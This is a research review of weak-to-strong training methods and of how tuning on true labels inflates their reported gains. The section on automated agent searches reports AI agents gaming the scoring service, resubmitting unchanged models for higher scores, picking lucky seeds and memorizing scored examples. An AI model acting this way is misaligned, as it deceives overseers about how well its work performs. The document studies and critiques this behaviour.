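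Reusing α for a different student is riskier. OpenAI used a higher value for its largest models, and Pawelczyk and colleagues found that higher values hurt small ones. In practice, the most important student would be larger than any for which researchers had been able to tune α with true labels, so they would have to extrapolate from smaller students. To show whether this works, researchers would need to publish PGR for several values of α at every student size, then check whether the values chosen on the smaller students are close to the best ones for the largest.

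A small number of true labels might be enough to avoid the worst mistakes. The confidence loss favours the student's answer wherever the two models disagree, so an overseer could train a student by plain finetuning, then have experts label only questions where it disagrees with the supervisor. If the student were right on 65 of 100 such questions, a 95% interval for its success rate would be about 56% to 74%. That would be good evidence for giving its answers some weight, but it wouldn't settle whether α should be 0.25 or 0.75.

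## Filters, probes and label corrections with thresholds to set

Changing the loss is one way to keep a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. Another is to change the labels themselves. A filter drops weak labels that look wrong, reweighting keeps them but gives them less influence, and a correction replaces them. Each approach adds settings of its own:

- A filter needs a confidence cut-off or a share of the data to keep.
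- A method that compares each question with similar ones needs a number of neighbours.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, needs a penalty to stop it from fitting the labels too closely.
- A method that trains a second classifier alongside the student needs a weight for the second loss.

Reweighting avoids a sharp cut-off but still requires guessing which labels are reliable. *DC-W2S* (2026), a method for scoring individual steps of biological reasoning, bases that guess on agreement among several weak supervisors and consistency between similar steps. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that neighbouring steps have the same correct label, which an overseer couldn't check without true labels.

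### Why the best share depends on the error rate

A filter removes errors but also leaves the student with less data. Suppose a supervisor ranks its labels by confidence and errors become steadily more common down the ranking. If the full set has an error rate of e, the top share s has an error rate of e·s. Suppose also that the student copies these errors and makes others for lack of data, at a rate of 0.05/s. Its total error rate is then

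error = 0.05/s + e·s

| Share kept | Supervisor 80% accurate | Supervisor 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.250 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 0.100 |

Keeping half the labels works best with the first supervisor but is harmful with the second, so an overseer needs to know roughly how accurate the supervisor is to choose well. The supervisor's average confidence estimates its accuracy only if that confidence is well calibrated, and checking calibration requires true labels.

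Held-out weak labels are unlikely to help set these thresholds. A student trained on cleaner labels disagrees with its supervisor more often, so a filter tuned on weak labels would probably keep too many labels. Nobody appears to have tested this.

A real filter can also help or hurt depending on the number of true labels. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) describes training medical image classifiers on a few true labels plus many labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to text. On one benchmark, a confidence filter kept about 51% of the weakly labelled images and raised their label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. The filter lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.005 to 0.007 when the training data included 20 or fewer true labels, but raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 when there were 50 or more.

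A rough guess at a filter's threshold is sometimes good enough. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) simulates filtering 10,000 examples, 30% of them clean. The error was similar whether the filter kept 20% or 50% of the data. It was almost twice as high with no filter, and about three times as high when the filter kept only 1%.

### Early filters and probes

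Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. On language tasks and chess, this helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping when they reached 70% to 80%. A milder filter might still have helped at those higher accuracies. In the example above, keeping 20% of the labels from the 80%-accurate supervisor gives an error of 0.29, which is worse than using no filter, but keeping half is better than either.

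Confident labels also tend to be for easy questions. When Burns and colleagues trained chess models only on easy puzzles with correct answers, the models improved on average but not on hard puzzles.

EleutherAI looked for doubtful labels using the student's activations instead of the supervisor's confidence. It fitted two probes to the weak labels, using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B before finetuning. One predicts a question's label from the 50 questions with the most similar activations, and the other is a logistic regression with a penalty of 0.01. EleutherAI used the probes as classifiers, as a source of replacement labels for the student, and as filters that drop the 10% of examples on which probe and supervisor disagree most. It also tried TopoFilter, an existing neighbour-based filter, which removed more than 10% of examples on seven datasets.

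All these methods performed poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes alone occasionally beat the student. Letting the trained student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy brought no consistent improvement either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* gives a theoretical reason for caution, because such relabelling does not meet the paper's criteria for successful generalization.

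EleutherAI then varied the number of neighbours, the penalty and the layer, and compared the probes' predictions with true labels. It found no clearly better combination. Using more neighbours improved results on some datasets but steadily worsened them on most, and logistic regression did best near the original penalty "when it works at all".

When hyperparameters are tuned on true labels, a method's failure is stronger evidence than a success that depends on the tuning. An overseer choosing from the same grid without true labels can't beat the best setting, so a method that fails at that setting will fail for the overseer too. If the method succeeds only after such tuning, the overseer's result could be anywhere between the best and worst values on the grid.

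That argument fully applies only to the probes' own predictions. EleutherAI didn't retrain students for each setting in the sweep, and it reports no results for filters that removed more or less than 10% of the data. Removing 10% may have been too little, because if a supervisor is right 70% of the time, even a perfect filter would raise the accuracy of the remaining labels only to 78%.

### Filtering by consistent answers

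Shi and colleagues have the supervisor answer each mathematics question ten times, writing out its reasoning, and use the most common answer as the weak label. The supervisor's confidence is the share of answers that match that label. In the first stage, the student trains only on questions above a confidence threshold. In the second stage, the trained student answers the discarded questions several times, a second threshold removes its less consistent answers, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on what remains from both stages.

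No part of the method trains on true labels for these mathematics tasks, and the supervisors are ready-made chat models. The important settings are the two thresholds, and the headline results use the pair that performed best on the test set. On MATH, PGR rises from 36% to 121% for the Llama student and from 66% to 127% for the DeepSeek student. The learning rate, batch size and number of epochs are fixed, but the researchers don't explain how they chose them.

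Shi and colleagues publish the result for every threshold, so readers can estimate the loss from choosing the wrong one. The table gives PGR after the first stage. The averages omit the 100% threshold, which has no reported result for DeepSeek on MATH.

| Threshold | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7% | 36% | 51% | 66% |
| 30% | 82% | 36% | 74% | 120% |
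| 40% | 85% | 64% | 83% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 66% | 78% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% | 81% | 81% | 54% |
| 70% | 99% | 113% | 83% | 61% |
| 80% | 95% | 100% | 76% | 44% |
| 90% | 96% | 94% | 73% | 7% |
| 100% | 60% | −13% | 70% | – |
| Average, 30–90% | 89% | 79% | 78% | 66% |

On GSM8K, almost any threshold beats plain training by a wide margin, and one picked at random between 30% and 90% does only 5 to 9 points worse than the best, so the gain depends little on tuning. On MATH, a random threshold does 34 points worse than the best for Llama and 54 points worse for DeepSeek, so on average the DeepSeek student does no better than with no filter.

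An overseer might instead pick the threshold for each column that has the highest average PGR in the other three. This selects 70% for both GSM8K columns and loses nothing. For Llama on MATH, it selects 30%, which loses 77 points and gives the same PGR as plain training. For DeepSeek on MATH, it selects 70%, which loses 59 points and ends slightly below plain training. The average loss across the four columns is 34 points.

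These estimates use measured scores, but the best scores include some selection noise, especially on the small MATH test. On the larger MATH test set, the DeepSeek student still did best with the 30% threshold (99%, against 76% and 70% for the next two), so the low threshold's advantage isn't just selection noise. Shi and colleagues didn't rescore the higher first-stage thresholds.

A high threshold makes the labels more accurate but leaves easier questions. As the threshold rose to 100%, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The DeepSeek supervisor answers only 11.4% of the MATH test correctly, so it probably gives consistent answers to few questions, and a high threshold may leave its student with too little data.

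The second stage is meant to recover the lost questions. It can make up for a poorly chosen first threshold. After a 50% threshold, the DeepSeek student's PGR on MATH rose from 76% to between 88% and 112%, depending on the second threshold. But in Shi and colleagues' own table for Llama on MATH, the second stage lowered PGR in 11 of the 15 combinations of thresholds, which contradicts their claim that it helps consistently. The second threshold can't simply be left out, because on GSM8K the Llama student gained nothing or got worse when it trained on all the second-stage answers.

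Gains are smaller on classification tasks, where the threshold applies to the model's output scores. On PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, the best of four thresholds raised the 14-billion-parameter student's PGR from 45% to 51%. The highest threshold gave that student no gain and cut the 7-billion-parameter student's PGR from 38% to 18%. But on a dataset of ethical judgments, the same threshold worked best for the larger student.

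### Using the student's own answers

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces weak labels when the strong model seems to know the answer. It first compares the strong model's answers on a separate dataset with the true labels and trains a classifier to predict whether the model will be right. On the target task, the strong model then trains on its own answer if the classifier gives it a probability above 0.8 of being correct, and on the weak label otherwise. Finally, a smoothing step mixes each remaining weak label with the labels of similar questions.

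The method has four main settings: the 0.8 cut-off, a weight of 0.9 on the original label during smoothing, a temperature of 0.1 that controls how strongly the closest questions dominate the mix, and a weight of 1 on the classifier's loss. All four stay the same in every experiment, which limits how closely they could fit any one task. The paper doesn't explain how the values were chosen or show results for other values. The remaining settings are mostly defaults from OpenAI's published code.

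The paper does report versions with parts of the method switched off. The table shows PGR with the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor.

| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Smoothing only | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 64% | 33% | 30% |
| Student's own answers, no smoothing | 67% | 38% | 38% |
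| Full method | 71% | 41% | 45% |

Switching off smoothing is the same as giving the original label a weight of 1 instead of 0.9, and it lowers performance by 3 to 7 points. Intermediate values of the cut-off could have a larger or smaller effect, but there is no curve to show which.

The classifier trains on true labels from ARC, a set of science questions. Those labels come from outside the target tasks, so an overseer could plausibly have them, but the competing methods in the paper didn't use them. In the third row of the table, training the classifier alongside the student raises PGR by 9 to 20 points over plain finetuning, even though the classifier's predictions don't affect any labels. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from extra training on correct answers.

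The source dataset is another setting to choose. Training the classifier on Winogrande, a commonsense benchmark, instead of ARC lowers PGR by about 8 points on SciQ and 4 on BoolQ, though both versions still beat plain finetuning. A larger change of task can make the classifier useless: when trained on ARC, it has an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on GSM8K, no better than guessing. A cut-off of 0.8 would then select questions roughly at random, and the weak labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

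### Predicting which weak labels are correct

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, the trust function, to predict from the supervisor's activations whether its answer is correct. They fit the network on a dataset with true labels, use it to rank the weak labels on the target task, and train the student on the highest-ranked ones. The paper reports recovery instead of PGR, but readers can calculate PGR from its accuracy scores:

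| Task | Supervisor and student | Random selection | Trust function |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 83% | 99% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 8B | 96% | 99% |
| MATH | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | −7% | 92% |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 38% | 50% |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 95% | 113% |

The ceiling in each case is a student trained on the same number of true labels. True labels enter the method in several other places:

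- The trust function trains on them. For general knowledge and mathematics they come from other benchmarks, and for chess from a separate part of the same puzzle collection.
- They usually determine how many weak labels to keep. For general knowledge, this is the number that are correct, up to 2,000. For the Qwen mathematics experiments, it is the number of correct answers multiplied by the trust function's estimated precision. For chess, it is fixed at 50,000.
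- The network's size, learning rate and other settings come from a grid search, probably scored on true labels, and then stay fixed within each domain.
- For chess, the researchers score each model with three ways of sampling its answers and report the best.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues stress that they use true labels on the target data only to set the number of examples, never to pick them. Every filter in a comparison gets the same number, so the ranking of filters is fair. But an overseer would not know the number of correct labels, and the reported PGR assumes that someone does.

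For chess, the paper shows what happens with other numbers. These PGR figures use the ceiling trained on 50,000 true labels:

| Weak labels kept | Qwen3 1.7B student | Qwen3 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −21% | −4% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 79% |
| 25,000 | 127% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 115% | 97% |

With 10,000 labels instead of 50,000, the smaller student would lose 52 points and the larger one 18. Some of this loss comes from shorter training, since each student trains for only one epoch. An overseer could make up for some of that by training for more epochs on the smaller set.

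The general-knowledge results may also benefit from overlap between datasets. The trust function trains on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. MMLU's auxiliary training set is about that size and includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, two of the target datasets. With the Qwen supervisor, the function's AUC is above 0.99 on both ARC sets and OpenBookQA, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't say whether they removed duplicates, so the function may have been trained on correct answers to the questions it was filtering.

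On SciQ and SocialIQA alone, the trust function still beats random selection for all eight students, by 1.3 points of accuracy on average. It beats a simpler filter by only 0.2 points. The simpler filter gives the supervisor five worked examples, then keeps the answers to which the supervisor assigns the highest probability. This filter needs no trained component, but the experiment still used true labels to decide how many answers to keep.

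When the right number is unknown, Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose choosing the trust threshold with a small set of true labels from the target task. They add a safety margin to the error rate observed among the selected labels and keep as many labels as possible while the total stays below a target. On chess, with 3,000 true labels and a target of 10%, the procedure kept 16% of the available labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. The formal guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. After a correction for trying 3,000 thresholds, the lowest bound on the error rate was 15%, so no threshold would have qualified.

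The procedure controls the error rate of the labels, but the MATH results of Shi and colleagues show that the cleanest labels don't always produce the best student. An overseer with 3,000 true labels could instead train students on different fractions of the data and use the true labels to compare their accuracy. At 40% accuracy, each score would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, small enough to detect the larger differences in the chess table.

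## Long method searches scored against true labels

With enough computing time, a researcher can try hundreds of methods, score each one on true labels and keep the best, so that the method itself becomes a tuned setting. In April 2026, Anthropic published a search of this kind in which AI agents did the research. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat dataset, while the best of the existing methods that two researchers had tuned by hand reached 0.23.

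### The search and its baselines

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise the larger Qwen3-4B-Base. The student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Some test questions came from the same collections as the training data and others from two new ones, so PGR reflected performance on both familiar and unfamiliar material.

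To set a baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about;
- unsupervised elicitation, which trains the student on labels it produces itself;
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

The best of the four reached 0.23. The authors don't say which labels they tuned against, so this figure may also come from tuning against true labels, though much less of it.

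Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction. Wen and colleagues removed all training and test labels from the workspaces, but an agent could submit a student's predictions to a remote service as many times as it wanted and get back the PGR. After five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

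The two results came from very different amounts of searching. The humans spent a week adjusting four known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and check them an unlimited number of times. How the search was organized also mattered. When the agents started without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and, according to Anthropic, reached almost three times the human result, which would be just under 0.7.

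Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | How it works | Some of its settings | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution strategy | Favours weak labels that match a pattern in the student's activations, then adjusts the student to answer consistently when the two replies swap places | 16 seeds combined, 15% of outliers trimmed at each end | 0.93 |
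| EM posterior | Estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the student's own preferences | Two rounds of re-estimation | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps examples whose weak labels fit those of similar examples | Top 50% kept, weights on four signals | 0.75 |
| Curriculum | Trains on the most confident labels first, then on all of them | 2 epochs on the top half, then 3 at half the learning rate | 0.68 |
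| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples from which the model learns little | Lowest 40% softened | 0.62 |

None of these methods trains on true labels, but each has settings that are hard to choose without them, such as the share of examples to keep. The agents probably chose many of these settings by comparing PGR scores. They also ran extensive ablations, removing components to see which helped. Someone who copies a finished method gets its settings too, but someone developing it with only weak labels might have chosen different settings or dropped the method early.

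### What a returned score reveals

Removing the true labels kept the agents from training on them, but the agents could still select methods using scores computed from those labels. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 15 points and the test has 1,000 questions, a rise in PGR from 0.40 to 0.46 means nine more correct answers. The agent learns from this rise that its last change made the predictions more accurate, so it can keep the change and build on it without knowing which answers improved. It couldn't learn this from agreement with weak labels.

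Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that reusing the same test questions during a search creates a problem beyond ordinary selection noise. The agent designs later candidates in response to earlier scores, so the candidates may come to suit those particular questions.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited submissions, "essentially our test set is a validation set". The 0.97 is therefore a peak on test labels, though they present it as a held-out result too. Some agents also exploited the scoring service, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the experiment. Submission limits curbed such behaviour only when they were as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

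### Selecting lucky seeds

An agent can also raise its score without improving its method by retraining with different random seeds. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent tried many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

This can inflate a score more than picking the best model from one large batch. A model that learns from a parent whose score was inflated by chance tends to give the same answers to the test questions, so it inherits some of the inflation, and the next round of selection adds more. Suppose that choosing the best of 20 seeds overstates accuracy by 1.2 points, as in the earlier example where each pair of models differs on 8% of questions, and that each generation inherits 80% of its parent's excess (an invented figure). After five generations of 20 models, the overstatement is 4.0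 points, or 0.27 in PGR with a 15-point gap. Picking the best of 100 models trained in one batch would overstate accuracy by 1.6 points, or 0.11 in PGR. Wen and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between seeds.

The method that scored 0.93 pools the predictions of 16 models trained with different seeds, so its result depends less on the luck of any one, whereas selecting among seeds makes a result depend more on luck.

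In a later study from the same research programme, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods against problems such as deception and sycophancy. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. Honest searches also benefit from luck, and the researchers warn that their best result is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

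### How much other long searches overfit

Sun and colleagues measured the overstatement in a search much longer than most searches people run. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier of forest types, and the simplest rule kept whichever change scored best on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, accuracy on that set rose by an average of 0.43 points more than accuracy on 50,000 unused examples. The real improvement was 7.04 points, so only about 6% of the apparent gain was not real. Nearly a fifth of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. With 10,000 scoring examples, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points.

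An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, is at the other extreme. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It developed its method on data from six models, and the researchers tested each version on a seventh. Over 34 versions, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With so few models to check against, the agent fitted their peculiarities and did not get better at predicting the score of a new one.

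The number of scoring examples also mattered in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), where a loop repeatedly revised a language model's instructions. In the four planned runs on each of two classification tasks, scoring with 256 examples instead of 16 reduced the overstatement by 13.6 and 12.5 points, though only the second reduction was statistically clear. Accuracy on new examples was 6.5 and 1.8 points higher, but those differences could easily be due to chance. A small scoring set may therefore distort the reported gain far more than it lowers the system's accuracy.

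Selection can also favour a particular piece of code over the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared programs that research agents had selected for their scores with new programs written to the same specification. The selected programs scored about 0.4 points higher across 31 classification tasks, but in one analysis nearly all of that advantage came from a single task. Someone who rewrote one of Anthropic's methods from its description might lose a similarly small amount.

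Many benchmarks may show only modest overfitting because successful methods are simple. A few lines of instructions can't hold the answers to thousands of test questions. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* by asking a fresh agent to reproduce a result from a very short prompt and the training data. When they deliberately caused overfitting, the agent could no longer reproduce the results this way. In Anthropic's search, methods grew more complex at first, but later PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring, although counting lines of code would not reveal that an agent had picked a lucky seed.

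Luck alone is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. With the illustrative gap of 15 points and 1,000 test questions, the difference would be 11 points of accuracy, or nearly nine standard errors of a single score. Much of the gain on chat data is therefore probably real, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it the agents could have achieved without feedback from true labels.

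### Transfer to mathematics and coding

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the methods to tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The student had to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct in one task, and solutions to coding problems in the other. The best chat method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about twice as high as the best hand-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but had a negative effect on coding.

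The second method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. It failed because the student lacked an ability the method needed, so better settings might not have helped.

The researchers kept the components of both methods fixed but allowed themselves to retune the hyperparameters for each task. They don't say which labels they used for retuning. According to the summary in SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, the scoring service in the released code holds the true labels. If the researchers tuned with that service, 0.94 and 0.47 also came from true-label tuning, and the methods might have done worse with weak-label tuning or their original settings. The transfer test would then show that the general approach carries over to other tasks, but not that an overseer without true labels could set it up.

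### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the base model's knowledge. The method corrects weak labels using the strength of the base model's preference between two replies, and those preferences were too weak to support useful corrections. The researchers had prompted the model only for a single token, A or B. Letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the full replies, might have produced a stronger signal. More generally, they conclude that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data on which the agents developed them.

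Accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method lost its effect in production. The full research post identifies it as EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the chat dataset. If that is right, the trial provides no direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

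### Why the falls don't measure shrinkage

The fall from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on coding does not isolate the effect of losing true labels, because the task, the data and the gap between supervisor and ceiling all changed. Coding may be harder for any weak-to-strong method, in which case the fall overstates the shrinkage. If the researchers retuned on true labels, the fall could also understate it. The small fall on mathematics, from 0.97 to 0.94, has the same problems.

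The production trial changed even more, including the student, the training system and the scale. Its result also isn't a PGR, and Wen and colleagues don't report the gap needed to convert it to one.

No independent rerun of the released code seems to have appeared. The simplest useful one would retrain the 0.97 method with new seeds and score it on chat questions that the service had never used. Any fall in its score would be selection noise. Each training run takes less than two hours. If agents took part, the code would have to run in a properly isolated mode, because SourcePulse notes that one local mode may give them access to the true labels.

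Measuring the rest of the shrinkage would require another search. Agents could search on mathematics and coding with true labels, then apply the best method to chat without changing any of its settings. Researchers could compare its PGR with that of the method agents developed on chat itself, using the same models, test questions and search budget. This would be more realistic than scoring the agents by agreement with held-out weak labels, which is a poor test because it would reward copying the supervisor. Each additional search would cost about $18,000 at Anthropic's prices.

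### The case for searching with true labels

Wen and colleagues defend using true labels during discovery because weak-to-strong training is one of the few alignment problems with a clear numerical measure of success, which lets agents test many ideas quickly. If the agents find a method that works across tasks, people could apply it where no such measure exists. Anthropic suggests, for example, using it to train agents to evaluate research that is hard to judge. On this view, selecting a method with true labels does no harm as long as researchers then test it on data not used in the search.

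This reasoning is sound, but the final test has to be strict. New questions from the same kind of task may not be enough. Wen and colleagues found that some methods for mathematics and coding exploited dataset patterns that also held in the supposedly unfamiliar test questions. They therefore recommend searching on several datasets and testing on entirely new ones. Researchers should also keep the settings fixed for that test, or they would be selecting on true labels again.

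Chen, Wen and Kirchner later followed a version of this plan. Their agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers chose among the leading methods with the help of a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers then ran a final test on simulated conversations, which had not influenced the choice. The chosen methods usually beat the untrained models there too, whereas methods developed on only one benchmark did not generalize. The April search used a single chat dataset, so its findings may not generalize either, although the later study concerned different problems and did not use weak supervisors.

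The choice of agent may also matter. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes twelve unsupervised runs on recordings of Quran recitation. One agent consistently kept its solutions general even when that lowered its score, while another memorized the examples that determined its score. Ranking methods by score alone would favour the second agent.

A harder objection is that results on tasks with true labels may not extend to tasks without them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite the Anthropic search as an example of agents optimizing a measure while people still have to judge whether the results extend beyond the experiment. They argue that these judgments can be systematically wrong, and that the errors left after optimization will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents' second method shows how this could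 happen. It did well on chat and mathematics, so an overseer might reasonably have trusted it on coding. Without true labels, the overseer would not have seen that it made the student worse at coding.

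## What the same comparison showed for noisy labels and domain adaptation

Researchers in two related fields have tested many methods both with and without true labels for tuning, a comparison that weak-to-strong research lacks. In weakly supervised learning, a model trains on cheap labels that contain many errors. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a model trains on correct labels for one kind of data but must work on another kind that has no labels. In both fields, much of the reported progress depended on true labels that users of the methods wouldn't have.

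### Language models trained on labels from simple rules

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) retested five methods on eight English datasets. The tasks included sorting news by topic, judging whether reviews are positive and finding names in text. The weak labels came from hand-written rules, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains "beautiful". On the six classification datasets, a majority vote of the rules was right 55% to 81% of the time.

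All five methods train the same language model, RoBERTa-base. One is plain finetuning. L2R learns how much weight to give each example, MLC learns to correct the labels, and BOND and COSINE retrain the model on its own predictions. Zhu and colleagues chose each method's settings in three ways: with true labels for the validation examples, with the labels that the rules gave to the same examples, and at random. They chose the stopping point, the learning rate and, for some methods, a confidence threshold, so this is close to a comparison across a full grid.

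With true-label tuning, all five methods did better than the rules, and L2R and COSINE were among the best. With weak-label tuning, all five barely did better than the rules. The selected models were no better than models with random settings, so the weak labels didn't help in choosing settings. L2R and COSINE's performance fell more than plain finetuning's because their gains over the rules had been larger with true-label tuning.

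Zhu and colleagues plot each result as a percentage gain over the rules' own score, so a 10% gain on film reviews, where the rules are 73.9% accurate, would be 7.4 accuracy points. Like PGR, this measure is zero when the model is no better than its labels, so nearly the whole gain disappeared in their experiments.

### Using the validation labels for training

If true labels are available for tuning, they could also be used for training. Zhu and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa on the validation sets alone, with fixed settings, and it beat six weakly supervised methods in all but one case. Those validation sets contain hundreds or thousands of examples. With only 10 true labels per class, training on them directly still beat COSINE on three of the four text classification datasets, even though COSINE used the same labels for tuning and also had thousands of weak labels. With fewer than five per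 class, COSINE did better.

Training on both weak and true labels removed most of the differences between methods. Plain finetuning on weak labels, followed by a second round of training on a few true labels, matched or beat L2R and COSINE followed by the same second round. True labels that contradicted the weak ones were especially useful. Performance was best when around 50% of the true labels agreed with the weak ones, and dropped substantially when more than 70% did. If a supervisor is 80% accurate, about 80% of its labels in a random sample will match the true ones, so an overseer might do better to look for examples the supervisor is likely to have mislabeled.

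*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces these results on the older datasets but argues that those tasks are too easy. It introduces a harder benchmark with more classes, less balanced data and specialist subjects. On four of six older datasets, ordinary training needed fewer than 200 true labels to catch up with weak supervision, but on two of the new ones, 1,000 were not enough. On a dataset of chemical relations, better rules for weak supervision doubled the number of true labels that ordinary training needed to catch up, from about 800 to about 1,600.

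Part of the difference comes from counting labels in total instead of per class. One of the new datasets sorts banking queries into 77 categories, so 1,000 labels is only about 13 per category, close to the earlier figure of 10. Zhang and colleagues also used true labels to decide when to stop training on weak ones. Their results make weak supervision look more useful, but they don't show that it works without true labels for tuning.

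### Noisy medical images

Early stopping on weak labels worked much better in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. On tissue images with about half the labels wrong, plain training and ten specialised methods averaged 84.3% accuracy at their best epoch on the test set, 80.6% at the epoch chosen on noisy validation labels, and 67.0% over the last few epochs. Choosing the epoch on noisy labels therefore gave accuracy 3.7 points below the best epoch, but achieved about four fifths of the best epoch's gain over the last few epochs.

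With noisy validation labels, two methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy, while symmetric cross-entropy, which combines ordinary and reversed cross-entropy, lost almost none. This changed the ranking. DivideMix had the highest peak accuracy, at 92.3%, but symmetric cross-entropy did best with noisy validation, at 90.4% against DivideMix's 88.4%. Different methods lost the most when only 20% of the labels were wrong, so these results don't show that any one type of method is especially vulnerable.

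Noisy validation may have worked because of how the researchers made the noise. A trained classifier determined which wrong label an image might receive, but whether the image received one was largely random. Such errors leave the true class as a common label for every kind of image, unless the noise rate is very high. A keyword rule, in contrast, makes the same mistake on every review that contains the same misleading word.

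### Domain adaptation

A typical domain adaptation task is to make a classifier trained on labelled photographs work on unlabelled drawings, which are the target data. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 conference papers, 35 of which had official code. In 30 of these, the code selected models using true labels for the target data. Six papers reported using one of three label-free selection rules, but the code for five of them used true labels.

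They then tested label-free scores on 11 tasks. One score, information maximization, favours models that are confident about individual images but spread their predictions across all classes. When they used it to choose the method, settings and checkpoint together, accuracy averaged 68.7%, which is 13.9 points below the 82.6% they got by choosing with true labels. With a second score, which estimates target errors from errors on similar labelled images, accuracy was 14.8 points lower than with true labels. On every task, the models they chose with a third score did no better than guessing.

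Even these results relied partly on true labels. Musgrave and colleagues first discarded models that did poorly on the labelled source data, using true target labels to set the cut-off. Without this filter, selecting by the second score also yielded models no better than guessing. However, the accuracies for true-label tuning are the highest observed, so selection noise may slightly exaggerate the drops.

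Using a score to choose the method as well as its settings roughly doubled the loss. With the method fixed, choosing settings by information maximization lost an average of 7.0 points across 15 methods, ranging from 1.2 to 10.5.

The follow-up, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim's *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), used ten methods with 100 random settings each, and a million checkpoints. For each method, the researchers identified the label-free score that best matched true accuracy. The table averages their results over 30 tasks. Without adaptation, the original model scores 61.9%.

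| Method | Approach | Accuracy, true-label tuning | Accuracy, label-free tuning | Fall in points | Gain over original model, true-label tuning | Gain, label-free tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Information maximization | 70.9% | 68.6% | 2.3 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| BNM | Confident, varied predictions | 69.2% | 66.5% | 2.7 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| IM | Information maximization | 68.9% | 66.4% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
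| GVB | Adversarial | 68.0% | 61.7% | 6.3 | 6.1 | −0.2 |
| DANN | Adversarial | 67.6% | 62.2% | 5.4 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
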